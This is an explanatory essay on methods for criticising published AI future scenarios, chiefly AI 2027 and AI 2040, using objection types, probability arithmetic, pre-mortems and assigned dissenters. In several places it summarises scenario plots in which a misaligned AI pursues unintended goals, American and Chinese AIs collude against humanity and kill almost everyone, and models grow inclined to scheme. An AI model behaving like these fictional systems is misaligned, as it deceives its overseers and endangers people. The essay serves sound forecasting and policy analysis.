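# Red-teaming and adversarial critique of published AI future scenarios

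## What a published AI scenario is and how it can be attacked

A published AI scenario describes one possible future in which advanced artificial intelligence arrives. It sets out dated or ordered steps in enough detail that a reader can dispute a single step. Forecasting groups, government offices and think tanks write them. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. Millions of people have read it, including the US Vice President, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

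Red-teaming a scenario means deliberately looking for the steps, premises or numbers at which it fails. This differs from red-teaming an AI model, which means probing it for harmful outputs. Scenario authors often ask for such criticism. Kokotajlo and colleagues encourage readers to "debate and counter" their scenario. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, calls for adversarial scrutiny, like that given to climate models, of the forecasting models that project AI progress from trends in computing power. It calls for the same scrutiny of analyses of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Language models drafted most of the report's text under human direction.

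The best way to criticize a scenario depends on its purpose. If it is a forecast, it describes what its authors expect to happen, so a critic can argue that the events are improbable or wrongly dated. A recommendation describes what somebody ought to do and what would follow if they did. Its critic has to show that nobody could carry out the plan, that it would do harm, or that some alternative is better. Objecting that governments probably won't adopt the plan has little force, since its authors may well agree.

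An exploratory set of futures offers several contrasting stories without picking one. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, has five, each built from a different combination of six critical uncertainties. It leaves out any policy response by the UK government so that officials can test policies against each future. The five stories in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* serve a similar purpose, and the think tank did not choose them for plausibility alone. Calling one of these futures unlikely is therefore a weak criticism. It is stronger to show that a story contradicts itself or that the set omits an important future.

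### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AIs to do AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. China steals the company's model in early 2027 and stays a few months behind. By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals other than those its makers specified. The safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks their memo. In October a committee of company and government people votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits into two endings. In the race ending, they vote 6–4 to continue. Superintelligence,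 AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, arrives by the end of 2027. The American and Chinese AIs later make a deal at humanity's expense, and in mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, rebuilds around AIs whose reasoning people can read, and reaches superintelligence in April 2028 with a small committee in charge of it. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending as the course that seemed most plausible to them, and they do not offer the slowdown ending as a roadmap.

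AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, followed in July 2026; Axios' *First look* (2026) covered it on the 9th. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario begins much like *AI 2027* and would reach superintelligence in 2030, but the US government proposes a verified slowdown to China, and China agrees. The two countries jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones (98.5% of them, by the authors' estimate) and move them into data centres that both sides can audit. AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while monitoring is installed, resumes at a cautious pace, and halts again in the mid-2030s at the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of those AIs then work on alignment,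 the problem of getting AI systems to hold the goals their makers intend, and superintelligence comes in 2040. The authors put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that even if it does happen, there is roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Plan A is thus a recommendation that contains a forecast. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but is not a named author, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario stipulates that America acts wisely, while its rivals have to behave believably. So "no American president would do this" and "China would never sign" carry different weight as objections, because the first disputes a choice that Plan A recommends and the second disputes a prediction it depends on. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that everything except the key recommendations is prediction, though he admits that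 readers find the two hard to tell apart.

### Kinds of objection

Most objections to scenarios like these fall under one of six heads, and readers have supplied real examples of each.

- A contradiction between steps: in the race ending the AI has the humans beaten by the end of 2027 and then waits until 2030, which puzzled Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland for the podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, from AXRP.
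- A missing step: nowhere in *AI 2040* does the US government simply take over the AI companies, a commenter under the AI Futures Project announcement pointed out, although it has the legal means.
- An actor who would not behave as written: the same commenter doubted that the politicians of 2028 would see AI and rivalry with China as one problem.
- A wrong number: a footnote in *AI 2040* had the world economy growing by "200x orders of magnitude", where the authors must have meant 200-fold.
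- A doubtful essential assumption: a reader of Astral Codex Ten wanted more on what Plan A would do if AI's improvement of itself stalled.
- A misleading frame or title: many people took "AI 2027" as a promise about the year.

An essential assumption is one whose failure would change the scenario's ending or its recommendation. Judging an objection mostly means finding out whether it challenges such an assumption. The objection to the footnote does not, because correcting the footnote would not weaken Plan A.

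Filan's puzzle is more interesting but probably does not reach one either. Lifland granted that the AI's position might be "a bit of a weird combination", since it is sure enough of its control to wait but not sure that it could manage without people. He also said the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The ending is the same whether the takeover comes in 2028 or 2035, because in the team's view humans passed the point of no return in late 2027. The question about stalled self-improvement is different, because Alexander himself writes in Astral Codex Ten that if the world is merely on track for some modest AI innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything".

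The missing government takeover is harder to classify. The commenter's case is stronger than it may look, because in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down five rival AI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Much the same team had already written something close to nationalisation as a believable American move. Plan A also relies on several companies being at a similar level to keep any one group from holding too much power, so a takeover would weaken the plan itself.

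The 2027 in the title was the authors' modal year for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people). The modal year is the single most likely one. The median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is later when a forecast has a long tail of late dates, and Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028. In November 2025, seven months after launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page explaining this. Lifland accepts that the title helped fix attention on that year. Critics also attacked the numerical model behind the date, in a separate and more technical dispute.

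### The arithmetic of detail

A critic can also leave the individual steps alone and object to how many there are. The chance that a whole chain of events comes true is

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier ones).

If a story needs ten steps and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty such steps, the chance is 12%. For a ten-step story to have an even chance, each step needs a chance of about 93%. A story also can't be more likely than its least likely step. Lifland recalls giving maybe a 10% or 20% probability to the specific goals that the AIs have in *AI 2027*, which alone caps the chance of the story exactly as written.

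*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known use of this arithmetic against early AI dates. It was written for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The paper sets a high bar for transformative AGI, which must be able to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The last column below shows the running product of the paper's estimates.

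| Event by 2043, given the ones above it | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
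| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The paper acknowledges the obvious objection that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and it names two ways in which its own framework could be unfair.

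One objection is that the probabilities may not be conditional. Suppose someone gives ten steps 90% each, judging each step on its own. The chance of all ten could then be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 90% if the same possible worlds pass every step, and 0% if every possible world fails exactly one. Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 35%, but that result follows only if the steps are independent. Steps in AI scenarios seldom are, because whatever makes one go well, such as a lot of money or AIs that help with the research, tends to help the next. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they did condition their probabilities. They assume that in a world on its way to AGI, people build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and the risks of war and regulation are higher.

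That answer is fair as far as it goes, but a footnote leaves one problem unresolved. They estimate the growth of chip production before wars and regulation, and they concede that the reverse order might make more sense in places. If the 46% for chips already includes some risk of war, the later 70% factor for wars counts that risk twice. Correcting this would not produce a high estimate, though. Removing all five derailment steps raises the product to only about 1%, and keeping them but treating the $25 step as certain raises it to 2.5%. Reaching 10% or more requires arguing that several of the first five steps succeed or fail together.

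A serious argument supports that. The 16% rests partly on pessimism about AI speeding up hardware, because chips are running into physical limits. In *AI 2027* the speed-up comes mostly from AIs finding better algorithms, which those limits do not rule out. If AIs that learn fast also make AI cheaper to run, the second and third steps are much closer to one step than to two. The estimate does allow for large uncertainty about how much computation an AGI needs, so the disagreement is about whether it allows for enough.

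The other possible unfairness is ignoring parallel routes to the same ending. If three independent routes lead to the same ending and each has a 35% chance, the ending has a chance of 1 − 0.65³, about 73%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they chose steps generic enough to cover the routes. The objection is stronger for a narrative scenario, because a narrative has to pick one route. Lifland told AXRP that once everyone defers to misaligned AIs which are running everything, takeover is "overdetermined", and the biological weapon is only the mechanism that the story happened to use. This argument defends the scenario's loss of control but not its extinction, since Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at under 50%.

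### Useful though false

Almost any detailed scenario is therefore false as written, and *AI 2027* does not claim to be an exception. Lifland says that adding detail makes a scenario less likely, and that choosing the most likely event at every point would make this problem worse. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month. The most likely version of any single month includes nothing extraordinary, but the chance of at least one such event over five years is 84%, so a story made only of the most likely months describes an unlikely five years.

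Some of a scenario's value comes from writing it. The team tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than a two- or three-month delay, but could not find geopolitics for it that seemed realistic. The team learned something about the problem, or at least about its own picture of it, and that finding does not depend on a committee's vote. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* turns this experience into a method, in which the writer attempts a plausible story where a proposed policy makes things better and sees where it runs into trouble. Sarma and colleagues make a different case, from defence planning, where planners choose contingencies that are plausible, consequential and require preparation, without waiting for agreement on the probability of war.

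This defence goes too far if it lets authors dismiss every failed step as a detail, because then nothing could count against a scenario. Authors should therefore give readers a list of the steps they stand behind. *AI 2040* has a supplement on its assumptions that partly provides such a list.

A critic who finds an improbable step in a forecast also has to show that the other routes to the ending pass through the same step, or that without it the ending becomes much less likely or much later. A critic of a recommendation has to compare it with the alternatives. For example, one objection to Plan A is that its US–China deal would collapse. Kokotajlo already ranks collapse as the second most worrying way for the plan to fail, and holds that the world would then be no worse off than if nobody had signed, because the plan has the parties destroy the computing power built since the deal. An objection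 to the recommendation therefore has to do more than show that such deals tend to collapse. It could show that the parties would not destroy the computing power, or that destroying it would start a war. A critic of an exploratory set of scenarios should look for a policy that does well in all of the set's futures but badly in a plausible one that it leaves out.

### What can happen to an objection

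Authors can accept an objection, concede it, rebut it or leave it unanswered. They accept it when they change the text or the model, as Lifland's team did after critics found faults in the timeline forecast. They concede it when they grant the point but leave the work as it stands. Kokotajlo, for example, now wishes that *AI 2040* had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China. They rebut it when they argue against it, as Kokotajlo does with the charge that Plan A sets up a global regulator.

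A single critique can have more than one of these outcomes. Lifland accepted some of the technical faults critics found in the forecast, disputed others, and rejected nearly all of the accompanying argument that such forecasts are not worth making. The outcomes record only how authors responded, so they don't measure how good a critique was. Authors can accept a trivial correction or rebut a sound objection, and they may leave an objection unanswered because they could not answer it or because they never read it.

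## Pre-mortems, which assume the scenario has already failed

In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a plan or forecast has already failed and write down why. Authors can run one on a draft before outside critics see it, and readers can run one on the published text. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise for business projects and gives the steps in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007).

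1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone, writing down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially ones they would normally keep back for fear of being rude.
4. Each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the list is complete.
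5. The project manager later goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein thinks projects fail partly because people with doubts don't voice them during planning. Asking what might go wrong invites people to criticise something their colleagues like. In a pre-mortem, the leader tells people the project has failed, so they are expected to explain why and can look clever by finding a good reason. McDermott (2023), who sat in on one of Klein's sessions as a new graduate, remembers wanting to say something insightful to show that she belonged there.

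In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. A member who had been silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that laptops in the field would take hours to run one of the algorithms, when users needed quick answers. The developers turned out to have a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. In another pre-mortem, an executive wrote that a billion-dollar sustainability project had died because interest waned when the chief executive retired. These examples illustrate the kinds of problems pre-mortems bring up, but Klein gives no comparison group, so they don't show that ordinary criticism would have missed them.

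### What the experiments measured

According to Klein's article, a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington found that prospective hindsight, which means imagining that an event has already happened, improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

The 1989 paper *Back to the Future* doesn't support the word "correctly", because its experiments measured the length and type of people's explanations, not whether they were right. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or only possible. Timing made little difference, but certainty made a large one. People explaining a certain event wrote longer explanations, and a larger share of their reasons were specific events that could have led to it. A second experiment suggested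 that certainty changes the kind of explanation people choose, rather than how long they spend on it. A gain of 30% could therefore mean, at most, that people gave more reasons.

The result still matters for anyone running a session, because the useful part of the prompt is the flat statement that the plan has failed. "Suppose it is 2033" probably does little by itself.

In 2010, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested how pre-mortems affect confidence in a plan. Their 178 participants assessed a plan for an H1N1 flu epidemic, using either a pre-mortem or another method, such as open critique or a list of pros and cons. The pre-mortem lowered confidence in the plan more than the other methods did. That helps if people were overconfident, but a sound plan would presumably lose support too. The participants were judging somebody else's plan, so they were more like a published scenario's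 readers than its writers.

### Failed forecasts and failed recommendations

A project manager can act on a pre-mortem by changing the project, but forecasters can change only the forecast. A pre-mortem on *AI 2027* might open with "It is January 2028, and no AI does AI research better than people." Useful answers would be reasons to move the date or widen the range, such as a war or a collapse in funding, which critics have built into rival scenarios. A forecast can also be too slow, so forecasters need another session that assumes everything happened a year early.

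A recommendation fails when people follow it and things go wrong anyway. A pre-mortem on Plan A therefore has to assume that both countries have already signed. It concerns the 15% chance of catastrophe that Kokotajlo estimates under the plan, not the chance that anyone adopts it.

### It is 2033 and the deal has collapsed

In *AI 2040*, the United States and China jointly raise a ceiling on AI capabilities in the early 2030s. This pre-mortem assumes that their deal has collapsed by 2033. Most of the reasons below for the collapse build on objections that readers have raised.

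| Why the deal collapsed | Step of Plan A it attacks | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| The two governments could not agree whether to ban a new training method | Governments settle safety disputes case by case | More disputes reach the two leaders, and each takes longer to settle |
| A new American president withdrew | The US stays in the deal after the 2032 election | Candidates campaign on leaving |
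| Inspectors found a hidden Chinese project, or thought they had | The two countries trace nearly all chips | Chip counts don't match sales records, and well-known researchers stop publishing |
| One side destroyed data centres in a quarrel about something else | Each side's newest chips sit where the other can reach them | One economy comes to depend on those chips far more than the other |
| Companies improved their algorithms faster than regulators could follow | Progress comes mainly from added computing power | Outsiders can't reproduce published methods, and small models catch up with large ones |

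Plan A itself describes part of a dispute over a training method that could break the deal. In 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning, meaning AI that goes on learning while it works. American regulators want a ban because they rely on studying a model before its release, but their Chinese counterparts see no problem. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay by a critic of the AI Futures Project, objects that treaties normally include a procedure for settling disputes, as the World Trade Organization's rules do. Plan A gives the two countries no step between shouting and destroying each other's computers. One of the plan's authors replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through with open research still improves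 on the status quo. That is a fair argument that the deal is better than no deal, but it doesn't address whether the deal would survive a third or fourth quarrel.

A change of president is the political equivalent of the chief executive's retirement in Klein's example. Alexander's precedents in Astral Codex Ten are mixed. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they lapsed, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. Plan A's citizen's dividend, a payment that shares out the wealth AI produces, begins only in 2033, at $25,000 a year, so Americans would vote in November 2032 before receiving any of it. One possible reply is that the scenario stipulates wise American choices. But the plan runs until 2040, so that stipulation has to cover three presidential terms, and advice that depends on three wise administrations in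 a row is much harder to follow than advice that depends on one.

If the scenario's numbers are roughly right, a hidden project would not have won by 2033. An author told a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement that the covert branch gives China secret computing power equal to about 500,000 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and half of those are used for AI research, a 200-to-1 advantage over the secret project. (This fits the estimate that inspectors would trace 98.5% of chips if China owned about a sixth of the world's stock.) The reader estimated that the secret project would reach superintelligence around 2044. A new design that needed far less computing power could bring that date forward, but a LessWrong commenter, replying under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, defends the model by arguing that such jumps have been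 rare. If the deal ended in 2033 over a covert project, the more likely cause is that the project was discovered, or that one side wrongly suspected the other of having one, since both sides know from the start that some chips are missing.

Plan A's deterrent is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side puts data centres where the other could destroy them, such as Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed sites invite pre-emption, seizure or destruction in a false alarm. The pre-emption worry seems overstated. A nuclear first strike may disarm an enemy, but destroying a rival's data centres does not protect your own, so it benefits only a country that would suffer less from losing the chips. The critic who asked for a dispute procedure describes such a case,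 in which China's economy relies less on AI chips and China comes out ahead once everyone's are gone. The same critic also makes a good point about false alarms. Radar can detect missiles in the air, but the evidence of a dangerous AI project may be the opinions of a panel of experts who disagree.

Kokotajlo's defence that a collapse would leave the world no worse off is strongest when a president withdraws in an orderly way and both sides destroy their new chips as planned. It is weaker after a covert project, whose chips inspectors may never find. It also overlooks algorithms, because Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which can't be destroyed the way chips can. One reader suspected that a collapse would leave dozens of labs that might build superintelligence, where previously Anthropic might have. The plan is meant to limit this by getting most progress from computing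 power, so it depends on being able to hold back algorithms.

### The failures the authors wrote themselves

*AI 2040* includes failure branches. The blogger Zvi names two in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In one, China cheats aggressively, and in the other, regulators approve flawed safety cases, the arguments companies make to show that a system is safe. Elsewhere the authors imagine regulators who defer too much to companies, and a leader who decides to scale up AI and dares the world to stop it.

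The covert project appears in both lists, and the defiant leader closely resembles the president who withdraws. The flawed safety case could not have appeared in the 2033 list, because in that branch the deal holds and both governments follow the rules, yet the AIs are still unsafe. A pre-mortem finds only causes of the failure announced by the person running it, and "the deal has collapsed" is a diplomatic failure. To find problems like the flawed safety case, someone also has to announce that it is 2041, the deal held throughout, and the AIs have taken over.

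Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a full shutdown of AI development, has in effect answered that second prompt. In comments that Zvi quotes, Soares expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers, and then to keep going when they should back off. One author has acknowledged a weakness in the same place. When a reader asked how the AIs of the late 2030s come to be good at philosophy, the author agreed that this may be very hard and wished the group had thought and written about it more carefully.

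### Scenario scrutiny

A pre-mortem starts from failure and works back to separate reasons for it, whereas the AI Futures Project's scenario scrutiny tests a policy by writing out its story from the policy forward. At every step, the writer asks what each actor would do next.

One of its tests is whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, with the main actors following their incentives. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that President Trump's tariffs and export policies follow no such logic. An author answered that the test is a sanity check. Needing a major actor to act against its incentives counts against a plan, but the plan's writer may still argue that the president will be irrational in the required way. Another reader wanted stories to state who has the authority to pause, verify and enforce. Asking this of Plan A reveals the missing dispute procedure.

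A commenter on the *AI 2040* announcement wrote such a story about the plan's control of algorithms, though without calling it scrutiny. An Indian company publishes a vague paper on a new training dataset, and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics notice that the model seems subtly smarter, though the benchmarks don't show it. The American AI agency has 200 staff, 50 of whom joined because they worry about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time its talks with India make progress, European and American companies have copied the method. A month later, there are early signs in tests that the models are becoming more inclined to scheme. The president, who is also dealing with a war in the Middle East and a speech about the fish, hears about the results after another month.

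No one in this story breaks the deal, and each decision is understandable when it is made, which would be hard to show in a list of reasons. The commenter concludes that regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two, and would rather dismantle the chip industry, since factories are physical objects that governments know how to control. The story is a serious challenge to Plan A because Romeo Dean, who co-wrote it, has accepted on a podcast that publishing research won't slow algorithmic progress enough and that most of the slowdown must come from regulators. The story is weakest, as the commenter partly admits, on how far good AI assistants would help an overstretched agency.

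One author replied with a story about how the commenter's alternative plan might go. In the story, it is 2040, the chip industry is gone, and talks on how to restart AI safely are dragging on. A secret project with 100,000 old chips has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years from automating AI research. The commenter doubted that the chips would still work, since they tend to fail after about five years. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan would turn out better, but by then they were arguing about chip lifetimes and the odds of detection, which are quantities someone could estimate.

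### Reasons without probabilities

All five reasons for the 2033 collapse are plausible, but readers can't tell from them whether the deal has a 5% or a 10% chance of ending in any given year. At a constant 5% yearly risk, the deal has a 57% chance (0.95¹¹) of surviving the eleven years from 2029 to 2040. At 10%, it has a 31% chance. The authors give their own estimates in a supplement on the deal's decline, and anyone who thinks the deal is too fragile has to dispute those figures. A long list of reasons for failure isn't enough, because a capable group can produce one for any plan, including racing ahead or shutting everything down.

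Early signs have a related weakness, since people can see one and do nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make both sides more open to slowing down. Zvi likes the idea but doubts that anyone would honour such an agreement, because people have so often crossed supposed red lines.

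The participants also share the authors' blind spots. A group that expects superintelligence around 2030 is unlikely to write a pre-mortem that says "It is 2040, the deal held, and superintelligence had never been close." Yet Zvi, who takes Plan A seriously, says adopting it would be a very large mistake if superintelligence was never close. The authors did get criticism of their draft from Richard Ngo, who disagrees with much of their framing.

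The scenario may have been written with less help on Chinese politics. One reader noticed that it separates the interests of the president, Congress and the heads of the AI companies, but treats China almost as a single actor. Xi and the party elite might lose power under a deal that made ordinary Chinese people rich. Another commenter replied that losing the race to America would endanger those leaders more, which may well be right. But a group of American forecasters could easily list many reasons for the collapse without mentioning a split in the Chinese leadership.

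## Assigned and paid dissenters

People who run a pre-mortem on their own scenario tend to share its blind spots. Another approach is to give one person the job of disagreeing. This assigned dissenter argues against the work whether or not they disagree with it, while an authentic dissenter does so because they think it is wrong. The same person can be both, as Richard Ngo was when the AI Futures Project paid him to criticise *AI 2040*.

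The classic assigned dissenter is the devil's advocate. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, as the social psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In research on business decisions, a devil's advocate attacks the group's proposal without having to offer another, while in dialectical inquiry the critic must also propose an alternative. Cosier calls this a fundamental difference and suggests that the attack alone may be enough to bring the benefits.

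That may be true of a forecast, which can be wrong even if nobody has a better one. Critics of a recommendation like Plan A have to compare it with alternatives, so they need dialectical inquiry. A devil's advocate might argue that the deal between the United States and China would collapse. A critic using dialectical inquiry might instead assume that neither government much wants to race, and work out what plan follows.

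### Experiments with assigned critics

Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of these methods in the fifty years after the first study. Experiments, mostly on students, favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies, mostly on working managers, support dialectical inquiry. Fjermestad points out that the managers' groups had leaders and the experimental groups did not, which may explain some of the difference.

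Either method seems to work better than talking until everyone agrees. Fjermestad cites a 1986 study by Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan as evidence that both can improve decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, used new data to explain why. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and made better use of their members' abilities than consensus groups did. So an assigned critic can probably bring out a doubt that one of a scenario's authors already has. It is less clear that the critic can supply knowledge that nobody in the room has, such as how the Chinese leadership might split.

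Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). In a later laboratory experiment, *Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry Effects*, groups with a devil's advocate considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups using dialectical inquiry did. This is a little surprising, since only dialectical inquiry requires an alternative. Perhaps a ready-made alternative narrows the discussion to two options. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation on the techniques of American intelligence analysts, also found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy.

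Most of this research compares an assigned critic with no critic, or one procedure with another. Nemeth tested whether the critic has to believe the criticism. In an experiment she began in 1998, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much to award the victim of an injury. They could choose any of eight bands, from $1–75,000 to over $525,000, and everyone favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages that participants saw from the others. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant, and the third either agreed too or argued for a high award. When the third dissented, the arguments were always the same, but participants learned either that this was the dissenter's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

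Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced an authentic dissenter had more thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate had more thoughts supporting their initial position. Nemeth concludes that the technique has the opposite of its intended effect. But she reports a comparison with people who faced an authentic dissenter, so it does not show that a devil's advocate is worse than no critic.

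Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps a group more when the group knows the advocate's real opinion. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, with an accomplice typing the same scripted dissent in every version. The accomplice was presented as an authentic dissenter in one version and as a devil's advocate in the other three, where the advocate's real opinion was unknown, known to oppose the script, or known to match it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could. Only authentic dissent led to more solutions and more creative ones. Even an advocate who was known to believe the argument brought no benefit, although the only difference from the authentic dissenter was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue the position.

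These results are compatible with Schwenk's, because an assigned critic can be better than none and still be worse than a real opponent. Nemeth's experiments measured people's thoughts and solutions, which don't show whether a group would have made the right decision. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, provides better evidence on that. In their study, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. The groups could identify the best candidate only by pooling what each member separately knew, and real disagreement at the start helped them do it. A scenario team should therefore look first for someone who really disagrees, and appoint a devil's advocate if it can't find anyone.

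### How role-playing can harden a view

Nemeth's explanation is that people can't persuade a critic who is playing a role to drop the objection. If they know the critic is playing a role, they treat the exchange as an exercise. A critic who believes the objection and keeps pressing it forces them to consider that they may be wrong. According to *Better Than Individuals?* (O'Connor and Nemeth, 2019), this helps people think more widely even when the dissenter is mistaken.

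Scripts gave assigned and genuine dissenters equally good arguments in Nemeth's experiments, but in practice the assigned dissenters' arguments would be worse. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research that found assigned advocates often struggle to argue for things they do not believe and raise superficial objections. Their colleagues may also come to dislike them. A team that easily answers weak objections may become more confident in its scenario because it thinks it has dealt with the opposition.

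The same paper suggests giving the role to an AI agent, which would spare a colleague the unpopularity. It cites an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which a devil's advocate built on a language model could improve groups' decisions in risk-prediction tasks under the right conditions. But if Nemeth is right about conviction, such an agent would be more useful for finding objections than for getting authors to take them seriously.

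An assigned dissenter's effort may partly make up for missing conviction. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes a company that, after choosing a stock to buy, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong. The writer must then defend the memo under questioning. Nemeth says this is "like a clone of authentic dissent", though she bases that on the company's practice, not on an experiment.

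### Richard Ngo's year with AI 2040

According to the podcast Manifold, Ngo is an independent AI researcher who used to forecast AI's capabilities and risks on OpenAI's governance team. He spent about a year as a part-time consultant to the AI Futures Project, mostly criticising *AI 2040* and suggesting improvements. The authors addressed some of his points, then asked him to write up the rest for publication at the launch. They did not review what he wrote. Zvi gives its title as *Selective Optimism*.

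The idea has a precedent in the comments on *AI 2027*. A climate researcher who worried that such scenarios harm some readers' mental health wanted stricter review before publication. The researcher proposed that a sample of experts, including critics of short AI timelines, should have to vouch for the work's rigour. A milder suggestion was to publish experts' commentary alongside the scenario, so that less informed readers could see the main disagreements.

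Kokotajlo replied that about a hundred people had commented on drafts, and that Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of short AI timelines, had read one and liked it. He did not see how sceptics' approval would help anxious readers, since it would make the scenario harder to dismiss. But he thought it was a good idea for sceptics to publish critiques alongside the scenario, and said the group might do "some version of that" in future. Ngo's essay appeared fifteen months after *AI 2027*.

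Kokotajlo was right to prefer published criticism to a requirement that critics vouch for the work. The requirement would let people who reject early dates block even a carefully argued forecast that contains them. With published criticism, authors can still publish claims that turn out to be wrong, and readers are more likely to notice the errors. A published critique is also more informative than a report that Marcus liked a draft, because he could like it and still disagree with its most important claims.

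### Forecast and recommendation

Ngo's first criticism is that *AI 2040* is an "optimistic forecast", somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation. He grants that this lets the authors show in detail how the parts of a good future might fit together. But readers can't tell which events the authors want, which they are neutral about, and which they dislike but included for realism.

His main example is the handover of power to AIs. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo thinks this is much too fast for most people to understand and consent to. He also thinks international regulators would have to run a coordinated handover, whereas the citizens of each country ought to decide how much influence AI has there. The authors might agree but believe that nothing slower is feasible. Readers can't tell,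 because an optimistic forecast leaves out both implausible and undesirable futures without distinguishing them.

Another example is the promise of "five centuries in five years" of progress. Ngo doubts that anyone wants this, including people who favour faster AI development. He concludes that choosing how optimistic to be is a political decision, and that the authors have ended up advocating faster progress than almost anyone else endorses. Opponents can now portray even committed safety advocates as wanting that pace. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind says in his own critique that Ngo makes this case well. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* is the group's reply to that critique.

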